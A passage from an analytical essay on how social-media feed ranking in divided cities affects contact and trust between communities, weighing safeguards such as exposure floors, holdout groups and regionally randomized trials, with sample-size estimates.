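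The answer depends heavily on the value of a tie. If each tie were worth 1 point, separate feeds would still raise trust by 1 point after five years. They would lower trust at that point only if a tie were worth more than 1.5 points, and there is no good estimate of its real value. *A comparative multi-method re-analysis of the longitudinal evidence for causal intergroup contact* points out that most published research on contact has surveyed people only once, so it can't show how a person's attitudes change when they gain contact, let alone lose it.

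The value of a tie probably also varies between residents, as the Bosnian and Cypriot experiments suggest, so the same feed change could help one district and harm another.

Ramos and colleagues did this kind of accounting for an increase in diversity, separating the path through trust from the path through contact. The accounting is hard because nobody assigned people's trust or contact at random, so anything else that affects both trust and quality of life, such as a change of government, could distort the estimated paths.

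### Safeguards and what they cost

The simplest safeguard is to report hostility per encounter as well as in total. This would have revealed the problem on the platform where weekly incidents fell from 50 to 20 while the remaining encounters became twice as likely to turn hostile. But to calculate the rate, a platform has to record or guess which community each user belongs to. That information is dangerous in a divided city, because a government could demand it or a militia could steal it.

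The hostile share of encounters also becomes harder to estimate precisely as groups separate and meet less often. With 1,000 encounters a week and 5% of them hostile, the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points. With 200 encounters and 10% hostile, it is about 4 points. The published results of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge and of Piccardi and colleagues' trial on X do not include the counts needed to calculate this share.

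The operators could also set a floor on exposure, such as requiring that at least one in ten posts in a typical feed come from the other community. This would have prevented the fall from one in five to one in fifty. But residents would get some posts they don't want, and the Boston experiment suggests that the mere presence of strangers can provoke hostility at first. A system could also meet the quota with posts that people ignore. A floor on posts from friends of friends, or on conversations that both people choose to continue, would protect ties better but would be harder to define. The operators would also need an exception for days when violence is likely.

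Researchers have tried only approximations of a floor on contact between groups. Chitra and Musco tested their penalty for narrow feeds only in a simulation. The 2020 Facebook trial increased exposure to the other side without guaranteeing a minimum. The Add News ranker used fixed shares of news stories, which do little to keep people in contact with each other.

A third option is a holdout group, a random sample of users who keep the old feed for years while everyone else gets the new one. The main difficulty is the sample size it requires. To have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.03σ, about what the six-month trial found for polarization, researchers would need roughly 17,000 people in each group at the end. If a fifth of participants dropped out every year, a five-year study would have to start with about 53,000 in each group. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge shows that outside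 researchers can run such a comparison for several months. A platform could run one far longer because its users don't have to install anything.

Holdout users may also be worse off, because if the new feed reduces abuse, the operators would be leaving them exposed to more abuse for the sake of a measurement. The operators would need a rule, set in advance, for ending the comparison if either group came to serious harm.

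Another weakness of holdouts is that the people in them live among everyone else. A northerner in the holdout group might still see southerners' posts, but southerners with the new feed would no longer see the northerner's replies. The two could lose touch anyway, and the comparison would then underestimate the harm. It would also miss any response by politicians or community leaders.

Randomizing whole regions deals with much of this. The platform would change the feeds of everyone in some towns and leave feeds in other towns as they were, then compare trust, friendships and violence over several years. Lowe recommends a two-stage version for contact programmes, in which researchers choose communities at random and then choose participants at random within them. Researchers can then compare participants with their neighbours to measure the effect of taking part, and compare those neighbours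 with people in untouched communities to measure how much the effect spreads to others.

Offline experiments have tried parts of this. The Nigerian programme for farmers and herders assigned whole communities, though only 15 of them. In Lebanon, researchers surveyed the parents of teenagers who had attended mixed classes and found mostly no effect on them. The Hungarian classroom researchers also compared school cohorts with different shares of Roma pupils. A larger share didn't affect discrimination, but it did lead to more friendships between ethnic groups, which sharing a desk hadn't done, so a study of deskmates alone would have missed this effect.

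Regional trials need many regions because people in the same town are affected by the same local news, politics and sometimes unrest. Suppose researchers survey 1,000 people in each of 40 towns, and 2% of the variation in trust comes from differences between towns. The 40,000 answers then carry about as much information as 1,900 from unrelated people. The smallest effect such a trial could reliably detect is about 0.13σ, which is larger than Lowe's average effect for contact. Surveying more people in each town would hardly improve this, but measuring trust in every town beforehand would help. Friendships between people in different towns would also blur the comparison. People in the chosen towns would not have individually agreed to take part.

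The six-month feed trial, the three-month Facebook trial and the week-long Bosnian experiment were much too short to track the slow loss of ties, and the contact experiments added contact instead of removing it. None of these studies reduced exposure between groups for years and then measured cohesion. The closest evidence comes from places that were already segregated, such as parts of Kenya's Rift Valley, but residents were not assigned to those places at random.
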